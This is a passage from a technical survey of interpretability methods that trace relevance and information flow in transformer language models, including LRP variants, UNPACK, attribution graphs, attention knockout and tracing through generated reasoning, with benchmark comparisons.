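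They tested the scores on Llama 2-7B by replacing tokens one after another, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. The area between the two resulting curves should be large if the ranking is good:

| Method | Film reviews (IMDb) | Next word (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
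| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The third row shows a later, simpler version of Chefer and colleagues' method, which multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and leaves out the relevance. Rollout alone did worse than random, but weighting by gradients made it competitive. AttnLRP did best and requires roughly as much computation as one backward pass.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order when comparing the two LRP methods with leave-one-out scores. For BERT on film-review sentences, the average Pearson correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. On IMDb, the two LRP methods were nearly tied at 0.26 and 0.25. It seems odd that CP-LRP, which ignores where the attention weights came from, should better predict the effect of deleting a token, since the deletion changes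 those weights. The researchers attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which extrapolates from the slope of the softmax at the actual matches. Removing a whole word can move the matches far from there. For predicting the effect of deletion, ignoring how the weights were computed may be better than accounting for it poorly. CP-LRP's improvement over AttnLRP came mostly from the middle and later layers.

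You and colleagues also show that when relevance is split equally between the two factors of each product, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. In $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, for example, if the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the factor 4 gets a relevance of 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the factor 2 gets 12 instead. In either case, setting any factor to zero changes the result by 24. They built two small attention networks without a softmax that computed the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, add that earlier LRP methods assign no relevance to the encoding of token positions, which also breaks conservation.

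Contributions that add up exactly to the output can still be of little use if most of that output is an arbitrary constant. A language model's logits, its raw scores for possible next tokens, have no fixed zero, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. In GPT-2 they lie around −100. *Every Component Is a Lookup* reports that starting AttnLRP's backward pass from the raw logit gave a useful ranking for only 6% of sentences, while subtracting the average logit first raised this to 99%.

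### Components, routes and tokens from one graph

Flow routes score the connections between components, and LRP methods usually score tokens, so their results are hard to compare. UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, produces both kinds of score from a single graph. It treats both attention and feed-forward blocks as selecting among vectors and adding up the selected ones. The selection consists of the attention weights in attention and the neuron activations in a feed-forward block, where each neuron adds a fixed vector to the position.

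UNPACK holds all the selections at their actual values and passes credit back from one output. Each head or feed-forward block first gets credit for how much it raised the logit of the chosen token. It divides this credit among the positions or neurons it selected, according to how far each one's contribution pointed in the relevant direction. The credit then passes to earlier components. For attention, it goes in equal thirds to the components that built the query, those that built the key and those that built the value vector. A limit on how much each division can magnify the credit prevents the kind of explosion that Chefer and colleagues describe. Without the limit, the token scores were no better than chance on 15 test prompts.

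The researchers tested the component scores on five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted one component's vector from the input of all later attention blocks, or of all later feed-forward blocks, and measured how much perplexity rose. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the rise in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention blocks and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward blocks. UNPACK predicted the effects of interventions on components rather well across this range of sizes, although the largest model tested is small by current standards.

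The test of routes used the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had used patching to establish which heads feed which. Some heads suppress the repeated name by influencing the queries of other heads, which copy a name to the output. UNPACK ranked the suppressing heads first among the heads feeding those queries, but only tenth among those feeding the keys. The other two connections tested also ranked near the top in the correct branch.

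These rankings leave out the heads of layer 0, the model's first layer, which got high credit on every prompt. When the researchers switched to sentences with three different names, and so no repeated name to suppress, one head that detects repetition fell from 4.4% to 0.2% of the credit, while a layer-0 head rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. The layer-0 heads seem to act like a constant that the model adds whatever the task. Seeing this required a second set of prompts, as it did for the generic heads in Ferrando and Voita's results.

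The token scores came from the same kind of test as AttnLRP's, on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. The average area between the curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for flow routes, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. The near tie between UNPACK and flow routes is surprising, since flow routes don't depend on the predicted token. Perhaps ordinary sentences contain little evidence for competing words, so knowing what information arrived is almost enough.

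Signed scores matter more in the sentences about names. In the "Mary and John" sentence, the first "John" should support predicting "John" again, while the second triggers the suppression. Over 100 such prompts in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the first mention got +48.8% of the total positive credit and the second got −18.1%. The first mention scored higher than the second in all five Pythia models, and the second scored negative in three.

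UNPACK also handles attention sinks better when it uses contributions instead of weights alone. With weights alone, the beginning-of-sequence token received the most credit in 32% of the prompts about names. With contributions, it never received the most credit, though it still received 19% of the positive credit on average.

### A word that only steers attention

ALTI, flow routes and CP-LRP trace the information that attention moves between tokens, but they treat the attention weights as fixed. So if a word affects the output only by changing those weights, these methods can't attribute that effect to it.

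Suppose a decoder with one layer and one head reads "21", "27" and "shortest", and gives its answer at the last position. A positive output means the answer is 21, and a negative output means 27. The value vectors are single numbers: 1 for "21", −1 for "27" and 0 for "shortest". The residual connection from "shortest" doesn't affect the output either. The query of "shortest" has a scaled match of 4 with "21" and 0 with "27" and itself, so the attention weights are 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, and the output is 0.95.

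If we replace "shortest" with "longest", whose query has a match of 4 with "27" instead, the output becomes −0.95. The last word therefore decides the answer, yet the contribution of "shortest" to the original output is exactly zero, while "21" contributes 0.965 and "27" contributes −0.018. CP-LRP would give the same three numbers. In a network whose vectors have more entries, ALTI could give "shortest" a positive score because the residual connection keeps its vector at the last position. But the score would be just as high if that vector had no effect on where the head attended.

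AttnLRP does give "shortest" some credit here, but only 0.05, compared with 0.53 for "21". Half of the output's relevance goes to the weights, and most of that half disappears at the softmax before it reaches the query. If we raise the match from 4 to 8, the word controls the head even more firmly, because replacing it now moves the output from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly −1. But its relevance falls to 0.002. The rule relies on the effect of small changes, and the softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1, so a small change in the query would change almost nothing.

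UNPACK would give "shortest" about 0.32 and "21" about 0.64. These scores look more sensible, but they follow from the decision to give queries a third of the credit. UNPACK doesn't measure how much the output depended on the query. If every word in the language had the same query as "shortest", replacing "shortest" with another word could never change the answer, but UNPACK would still give it about 0.32.

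### Explaining why a head attended there

The same gap affected the attribution graphs Anthropic published in 2025. These graphs describe a model's processing in terms of features, which are directions in its internal vectors that tend to respond to a recognisable concept. Separately trained networks called transcoders replace the feed-forward blocks and express the blocks' output as a sum of a few active features. The features are the graph's nodes, and each edge measures how much one feature influenced a later one. To keep these influences linear, the researchers froze the attention weights and added up the effects of all heads.

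Interventions support many of the resulting graphs despite this simplification. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built two graphs for the same prompts in Gemma-2-2B. One explains the next token, and the other explains a probe's score for how toxic the text is. Switching off the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off those found only in the next token's graph changed the token every time but hardly affected the score.

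For other prompts, the missing step is the most important one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Similarly, in a multiple-choice question, the graph leads from the letter B to the answer B without showing how the model found the right option. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that for many prompts the omission "renders attribution graphs useless".

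They fill the gap by applying the same kind of decomposition to the match between query and key. If the reader's vector is a sum of features $u_a$ and the vector it reads is a sum of features $w_b$, the match, before scaling, is

$$q \cdot k = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_b$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so one can list the pairs that drew the head to a position. (The full sum also includes bias terms and the part of each vector that the features fail to capture.) Kamath and colleagues also record how much of each edge in the graph passed through each head, to know which heads to examine.

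In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, without changing the value vectors. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. The researchers needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the others, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the change.

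The most striking case from Kamath and colleagues is a real example of a word that only steers attention. When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when the question has "red" instead, it answers "No". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear sign of this. In both cases, much of the information behind the answer came from the position of "banana", and the features it came from didn't explain why the answers differed. However, different heads carried the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". A graph with frozen attention contains the edges from "banana" but doesn't show that the colour in the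 question determines which heads carry them.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also explain matches between queries and keys by the features they share, but look for a few interpretable parts of the space where the model compares them.

These methods explain the match but not the attention weight, which also depends on the matches at all the other positions. Suppose a head has equal matches with two positions whose value vectors are 4 and 0. Each gets a weight of 0.5, and the output is 2. Deleting the second position doubles the output to 4, even though that position contributed nothing to the output and isn't in the list of feature pairs that explains the match with the first. Kamath and colleagues can compute this list for every position, including features that lower a match, but they still have to search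 by hand for the other positions that mattered.

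## Information flow as measured or blocked information

Methods that trace contributions measure vectors by their length or direction. Information theory instead measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another, which is called their mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\, \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose half of all reviews are positive and half contain the word "superb". If "superb" appears in every positive review and no negative ones, the two combinations that occur each have a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the word and the verdict were independent. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If "superb" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, the mutual information is 0. If its presence matches the verdict 90% of the time,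 the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

Mutual information depends on how two quantities vary together over many texts. Both quantities are fixed for a single text, so a method that scores one text's tokens in bits has to add randomness.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A vector can contain information that the output doesn't use. Suppose a prompt names either Neil or Matt, equally often, and the vector at the last position has two entries. The first is 1 for Neil and 0 for Matt, and the second holds the answer. If the output layer multiplies the first entry by zero, we can read the name from the vector perfectly (one bit), but changing the name never changes the answer.

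Trained networks also store information that they don't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence vectors can encode linguistic properties that are irrelevant to the task. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts lead to different hidden states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets those conditions. The hidden states therefore determine the whole prompt, although recovering it may take a lot of computation. Since every token is present in this sense, we can't tell from presence alone which tokens mattered.

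*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that a model can ignore information that is decodable from its vectors, and can use vectors from which the relevant information is hard to decode. In image models that count objects, the count could be decoded accurately from the final-layer vectors at the objects' positions, but these vectors had no causal influence on the answer. The middle-layer vectors at the same positions did influence the answer, even though the count could be decoded only poorly from them. This would make sense if each middle-layer vector holds evidence of one object and the model adds up the evidence elsewhere. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that a probe could read many task variables from a puzzle-solving model, but removing the directions the probe used had about as much effect as removing random ones.

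### Attention and informative vectors

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested whether attention picks out the most informative vectors in the classifiers from the 2019 debate. They ranked the vectors in each text by attention weight and pooled vectors of the same rank across texts. They then estimated the mutual information between each pool and the network's output, and compared the order of these estimates with the order of the weights, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts errors near the top more heavily.

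The average correlation was 0.80 for additive attention, the kind in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system, and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention. With additive attention on top of a recurrent network, it was 0.92. These values are much higher than Jain and Wallace's, but they describe averages over a dataset and don't show that attention ranks the vectors correctly within a particular text. The order of the weights was also unreliable when they were close together.

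To find out how the match arises, Wen and colleagues retrained parts of the network. The correlation didn't fall when they kept the vectors fixed and trained only the attention layer. When they fixed the attention weights and trained everything else, it fell on every dataset, by 0.07 to 1.70. So attention learns to find informative vectors, and the recurrent network doesn't simply move information to wherever the weights are large.

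Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter had used, which imitate a network's predictions while attending elsewhere. The correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. This fits the earlier suggestion that an adversary could store the information from "waste" at "was" and attend there. For the same reason, the result doesn't establish that attention identifies the important words. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the vectors entering the attention layer, not the input tokens. Their measure also shows only that a vector contains information about the verdict, and the network might reach the same verdict without that vector.

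### The bits a prediction needs

Schulz and colleagues measure how much information a network needs to keep its prediction. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution, takes the signal $R$ at one layer of a trained image network and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ that has the same mean and variance:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

Each entry of the signal has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the entry passes unchanged, and at 0 only noise gets through. The network's parameters stay fixed while the method searches for the values of $\lambda$ that minimise

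$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_I$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is small when the network still predicts the chosen class, $\mathcal{L}_I$ estimates how much information still gets through, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that information is penalized. For an entry one standard deviation above its mean, the estimate is 0.64 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.19 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$. Each location's score is the sum of the estimates for its entries. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero.

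The estimate is never too low, so a location with a score of zero passes no information. If the network still makes the same prediction despite the noise, it does not need that location. But if $\beta$ is too large, noise replaces everything and the prediction is lost, so the zeros no longer mean anything. The method adds noise to all the zero-scoring locations at once, so the guarantee applies to them together. Leave-one-out has no such guarantee, as its zeros for both "superb" and "delightful" show.

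However, the network may normally use a location that it can do without. A bottleneck could let "superb" through and replace "delightful" with noise even if the network had relied on both. Schulz and colleagues note that their method may discard some evidence when a picture contains several objects of the same class, and that scores vary slightly between runs.

They compared the method with ten others on two image networks, and it did best in five of six settings. Four of the six used the same kind of test as Achtibat and colleagues, the area between two replacement curves, but replaced parts of the image instead of tokens. The improvement there was small, for example 0.582 against 0.555 for the best other method on one network. The other two settings measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box around the object, and the improvement was much larger, at 0.620 against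 0.468 and 0.593 against 0.441. But this is closer to a test of plausibility, because if a network recognises trains by their tracks, pixels outside the box should get high scores.

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT, adding the noise after layer 9. They removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the target class dropped. They compared the method with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered versions of the text, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from a blank input to the real one.

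| Method | IMDb (film reviews) | MNLI (sentence pairs) | RTE (sentence pairs) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.059 | 0.029 |

The bottleneck did best on every dataset here except AG News, but its performance depends on the settings. On IMDb it worked best after layers 1, 8 and 9, and with a very small $\beta$ it let nearly everything through and no longer separated the tokens needed for the prediction from the rest. By layer 9 each position also holds information from other tokens, so bits at the position of "liked" may come partly from the words around it.

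### Information about a message

A bottleneck measures how much of a signal gets through, regardless of what the signal is about. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) instead ask where information about a particular quantity travels. They call this quantity the message, $M$, which could be a stimulus in a brain experiment or the correct label in a neural network.

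Two connections can together carry all the information about $M$ even if neither signal alone has any mutual information with $M$. For example, suppose $M$ and $Z$ are independent random bits. One connection carries their exclusive-or, $M \oplus Z$, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A second connection carries $Z$. Each signal alone has zero mutual information with $M$, because $Z$ is independent of $M$ and $M \oplus Z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $M$ is. But a node that receives both signals can recover $M$ exactly. If we defined a connection as carrying information about $M$ only when its signal has positive mutual information with $M$, the message would disappear from the network and then reappear.

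The solution is to consider what a signal adds to other signals. Once we know $Z$, the signal $M \oplus Z$ provides one bit about $M$. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that information about $M$ flows on a connection $E$ if some set $S$ of other connections at the same time gives

$$I\big(M;\, X(E) \mid X(S)\big) > 0$$

where $X(E)$ is the signal on $E$, and the bar means that we already know the signals on $S$. (The set can be empty.) It isn't enough to try one other connection at a time, because $M \oplus Z_1 \oplus Z_2$ reveals $M$ only to someone who knows both random bits. Nor can $S$ always be all the other connections. If two connections carry copies of $M \oplus Z$ and two more carry copies of $Z$, any three of the signals already reveal $M$, so the fourth adds nothing.

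With this definition, information about the message can't vanish and then reappear, and an unbroken path leads from the input to any node whose output depends on the message. But the connection that carries $Z$ also counts as having flow about $M$, even though $Z$ is pure noise that isn't computed from $M$. No measure that relies only on observation can avoid this, because $Z$ and $M \oplus Z$ have the same statistical relation to $M$. Information can also be copied or dropped, so the total isn't conserved as it is in attention flow.

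In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested whether such flow predicts the effect of interventions. They first give two reasons why it might not. A node can hold a lot of information about the message $M$ but have outgoing weights of zero, so that removing it changes nothing. A node can also act as a gate, controlling how much information another node passes on. For example, another node might output $M + W$, with negative results set to zero, where the gate's signal $W$ is 0 half the time and −2 otherwise. $W$ carries no information about $M$ by itself, but removing it raises the information that reaches the output from 0.31 bits to 1 bit. A word that only steers attention plays a similar role.

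In the experiments, they scored each connection by multiplying the flow at its source node, in bits, by the size of its weight. They trained small networks on artificial data and on US census data, with income as the label and sex as an attribute that should not affect the prediction. Then they deleted one connection at a time. In the first layer, the correlations between flow about the label and the change in accuracy, and between flow about the attribute and the change in bias, ranged from −0.77 to −0.35, so deleting connections with more flow tended to reduce accuracy or bias more. In the last layer, the correlations were only −0.20 to −0.03, perhaps because the two output neurons duplicate each other.

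Flow was a much poorer guide in a larger network that classified handwritten digits, though even that network was tiny compared with a language model. The correlations there were between −0.19 and 0.12. Some of flow's success in the smaller networks may also come from the weights, which are part of the score and would predict some of the effect on their own. Even so, on the artificial data, gradually weakening the parts with the most flow about the attribute relative to the label reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 2 points.

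### Blocking attention between positions

We can test whether a model uses a particular route by blocking it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues call this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, they mask that pair's attention score, as a causal mask does for later positions, in every head of several consecutive layers. The softmax redistributes the attention weight among the other positions. They then measure how much the probability of the answer changes.

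The experiment used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". It tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each, including only prompts that the model answered correctly. For each layer, it blocked information flow in a band of layers around that layer, 9 layers wide in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J.

Stopping the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words ("is owned by") reduced it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The other words still had their effect in earlier layers than the subject when the two swapped places in the sentence. The model therefore seems to bring the relation to the last position first and then use it to find the right fact about the subject.

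The contents of the subject's vector fit this account, and again show that a vector can hold more information than the answer requires. Geva and colleagues listed the 50 words that the vector at the subject's last token most strongly suggested. In the upper layers, close to half were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the attention block's output at the last position pointed most strongly to the correct answer in at least one layer. Blocking the subject reduced this share to 30.2%, and blocking the other words reduced it to 31.5%.

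Later studies found that the routes depend on the model. Geva and colleagues had found that early feed-forward blocks contribute most to building the subject's vector in GPT-2, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers matter more than feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) extends the method to Mamba, a design that largely replaces attention with a running state. Mamba-1 relied heavily on the final token, while Mamba-2 spread its reliance more evenly.

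Researchers have also used knockout on models that process images. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks a robot's action positions from reading either its instructions or its camera images. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies errors caused by irrelevant images. It blocks later text from reading those images in layers 9 to 17 and measures how much that route matters by counting how many of the errors disappear.

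### A route and an input

Knockout leaves the input unchanged and blocks only a route through the network. It therefore combines the two approaches to relevance, since it uses the network's own paths of information but measures importance by intervention. Hase and colleagues tested several ways of removing an input, one of which is to block every other position from reading a token in all layers. Blocking fewer positions or layers shows which positions read the token and in which layers.

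Blocking attention to a token may have little effect even if the model uses that token, because the information can take another route. In a test in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), the answer position can't attend to the question in any layer, but it can attend to the punctuation and instructions in between, which can attend to the question. The test therefore measures what direct attention to the question adds to the information that arrives through other positions. Information can also move between positions before the blocked layer, a problem that Geva and colleagues reduce by blocking several layers at once.

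Unlike methods that freeze the attention weights, knockout can detect a word that only steers attention, provided that the word's information has to move to another position. The relation in "Beats Music is owned by" seems to be such a case. But knockout misses this influence when the word is already at the position that does the reading. In the earlier example with "21", "27" and "shortest", the word "shortest" is at the last position and supplies the query that makes this position read "21". Blocking the last position from reading itself barely changes the output, from 0.95 to 0.96, because the query doesn't depend on that route. Blocking it from reading "21" changes the output to −0.5.

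Knocking out a route can also have a large effect even when the route carried nothing. In the earlier head with equal weights on values of 4 and 0, for example, blocking the second position doubles the output. Because any knockout disturbs the computation, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares its knockouts with controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers.

*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) suggests another way to cut a connection, by feeding the open end a random value drawn from the sender's usual distribution. In the head with two positions, we could do this to the value vectors and leave the attention weights alone. If the second position's value were 0 in every text, cutting its connection this way would change nothing. This separates what a position passes on from its competition for attention, but it would miss a position that matters only because it draws weight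 away from others. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing each causal measure with a clear question it answers. Replacing the value shows whether the position's content mattered, while knockout shows whether the model's ability to attend to that position mattered.

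## Relevance that passes through the model's own generated text

Information can also leave the network as text and come back as input. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each word they write becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose a model reads the football paragraph, writes "Rackers kicked field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards", and then answers 21. It can find the answer in its own sentence, so it may hardly attend to the paragraph when it answers, although all three numbers came from there.

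Suppose a model writes a sentence and then an answer. The answer gets 0.9 of its relevance from the sentence and 0.1 directly from the prompt, and the sentence gets all of its relevance from the prompt. The prompt's direct score is then 0.1. Its traced score also includes the route through the sentence, which gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.0$.

If each sentence's shares sum to 1 and only earlier text can receive them, all the relevance ends up in the prompt, even when the model answered from memory. The total of 1.0 by itself is therefore little evidence that the model used the prompt. Tracing is useful for showing how the total divides among the parts of the prompt. If 0.1 of the answer's relevance went directly to the question and 0.9 went to the written sentence, which drew only on the paragraph, the direct scores would be 0.1 for the question and 0 for the paragraph. The traced scores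 would be 0.1 and 0.9.

### Composing the links back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method of this kind called CAGE. It starts from any direct score and applies it to every generated sentence in turn, scoring all earlier sentences, whether they belong to the prompt or to the model's own text. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each sentence's scores by their sum. If row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the shares that sentence $i$ draws from earlier ones, the traced scores are

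$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The entries of $A^2$ cover routes that pass through one intermediate sentence, those of $A^3$ cover routes that pass through two, and so on. The series ends because a sentence can draw only on earlier sentences. Rollout similarly sums over routes through the layers. In CAGE, however, relevance stops at the first prompt sentence it reaches, so the opening sentences of a prompt don't gain relevance from their position as early tokens do in rollout.

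Walker and Ewetz built the graph from five direct scores. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and records the drop in the log-probability of the generated text. Context length probing makes the same replacement but measures how much the model's whole distribution over next words changes. ReAGent replaces the sentence with another model's guesses. The other two scores are integrated gradients, and attention weights multiplied by integrated gradients. For comparison, Walker and Ewetz summed each prompt sentence's direct scores and ignored the links between generated sentences.

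They tested the rankings by deleting prompt sentences, highest score first, and measuring how fast the probability of the output fell. Two models (Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B), two datasets, two versions of the measure and five direct scores gave 40 comparisons. CAGE did better in all 40, by 11% on average, and the 3- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the models gave the same count and average. The gain varied widely. With perturbation scores for Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the area under the curve fell from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). With context length probing on the other dataset, Facts, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. Facts is also a rather artificial test of reasoning, because the prompt lists nine claims and asks for three of them, and the researchers sampled the three that appear in the output.

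The paper's abstract reports a larger average gain of 40% on a different measure. Walker and Ewetz inserted distractors into school maths problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the relevance. This measure assumes that every original sentence mattered about equally to the model, so it seems closer to a test of plausibility.

Dividing by the sum can make a weak dependence look strong. Suppose the model writes "Let me work through this", and removing the question lowers the log-probability of that phrase by 0.03, while removing the paragraph lowers it by 0.01. After the division, the question scores 0.75 and the paragraph 0.25, as if the phrase had depended heavily on both. Walker and Ewetz report that scores can explode along long chains without this step, and that negative scores flip sign from one link to the next. But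 because CAGE sets negative scores to zero, it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs of the tokens' scores. It masks the prompt tokens of interest, measures the change in the log-probability of the whole response, and passes that change back through the network so that the tokens' scores add up to it. On MorehopQA questions with Qwen3-8B, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.070, compared with 0.128 for the best other method and 0.146 for information flow routes.

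### Flow toward the answer

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, trace individual tokens using only attention weights, which they average over heads and middle layers. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight with which token $k$ reads the earlier token $i$. Their method, FlowTracer, first computes how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\, h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

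with $h = 1$ at the answer. In the small case above, treating the prompt and the sentence as one token each, $h$ is 0.9 for the sentence and $0.1 + 1 \times 0.9 = 1.0$ for the prompt, which is the traced score again. The new weights $W'$ then split what leaves each token into shares that sum to 1. The prompt sends 0.9 to the sentence and 0.1 straight to the answer, and the sentence sends on everything it receives. Text that the model wrote and never used again gets no flow.

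FlowTracer starts an equal amount of flow at every token of the question and ranks tokens by how much passes through them. A question token with a traced score of 0.001 starts with as much flow as one with 0.9, so dividing by $h(i)$ removes a difference that a relevance score for the prompt should keep. The method is better suited to ranking the words of the reasoning, which is how Dong and colleagues mainly use it.

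One experiment tested the ranking of tokens by flow on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Qwen3-4B-Base. It blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model write its solution again. Blocking the tokens with the most flow changed the final answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow. Correctness flipped in 14.9%, 4.5% and 0.5% of cases, respectively. This is good evidence that the ranking finds positions the model uses, but the experiment did not test blocking the tokens with the largest plain attention weights, so it doesn't show what the flow calculation added.

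The training experiments do make that comparison. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems rewards every token of a solution equally when the final answer is correct. Dong and colleagues multiplied the training signal by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five sets of maths problems, for solutions of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

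| Tokens emphasised | Qwen3-4B, 1K | Qwen3-4B, 8K | Qwen3-8B, 1K | Qwen3-8B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| Highest attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| Highest flow | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

Flow did best throughout, though plain attention gave about two thirds of the improvement in the smaller model. The paper says the advantage grows with longer solutions, but this holds only for the smaller model. In the larger one, the gain over ordinary training shrank from 4.0 to 2.1 points.

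The tokens with the most flow were mostly punctuation, line breaks, variable names and operators. When Dong and colleagues emphasised only delimiters, the smaller model reached 38.8% on the shorter solutions, close to the full method's 39.4%, while emphasising only content words gave 37.6%. These positions may hold a summary of the text before them, as full stops seemed to do in the recurrent classifiers. Dong and colleagues say they do not claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning, and they use it only as a graph from which to extract routes to the answer. The training gains show that the scores help choose which tokens to emphasise in training, but not that the scores are faithful for any particular answer.

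### Evidence from images

The same problem arises when a model answers questions about a picture. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the evidence is a police officer's cap. Direct scores ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the strongest route through the model's written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all routes, including those through the words "wearing" and "badge", raised it to 2nd.

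Their method, VTRACE, builds its links from contributions instead of attention weights. It subtracts the average transformed value vector of all image tokens from each image token's vector, does the same for text, and measures how far each remainder points in the direction of the reader's update. It then sums over all routes with a formula like CAGE's, multiplying each link by a fixed factor. Because text tended to score higher than images, VTRACE also masks the image, the text and both together, computes Shapley values for image and text, and rescales the scores to match. This changes the balance between image and text but not the order of the image patches.

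Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including rollout, AttnLRP, information flow routes and FlowTracer, on six sets of visual questions with Qwen3-VL-8B. When they removed image and text tokens in order of their scores, VTRACE's area under the curve was 18.0% lower (better) than the strongest alternative's. When they restored tokens in that order, it was 7.1% higher (also better). Most of the improvement came from tracing through several steps. Without it, the area under the removal curve rose from 0.187 to 0.273, whereas leaving out the subtraction or the rescaling raised it only to 0.200.

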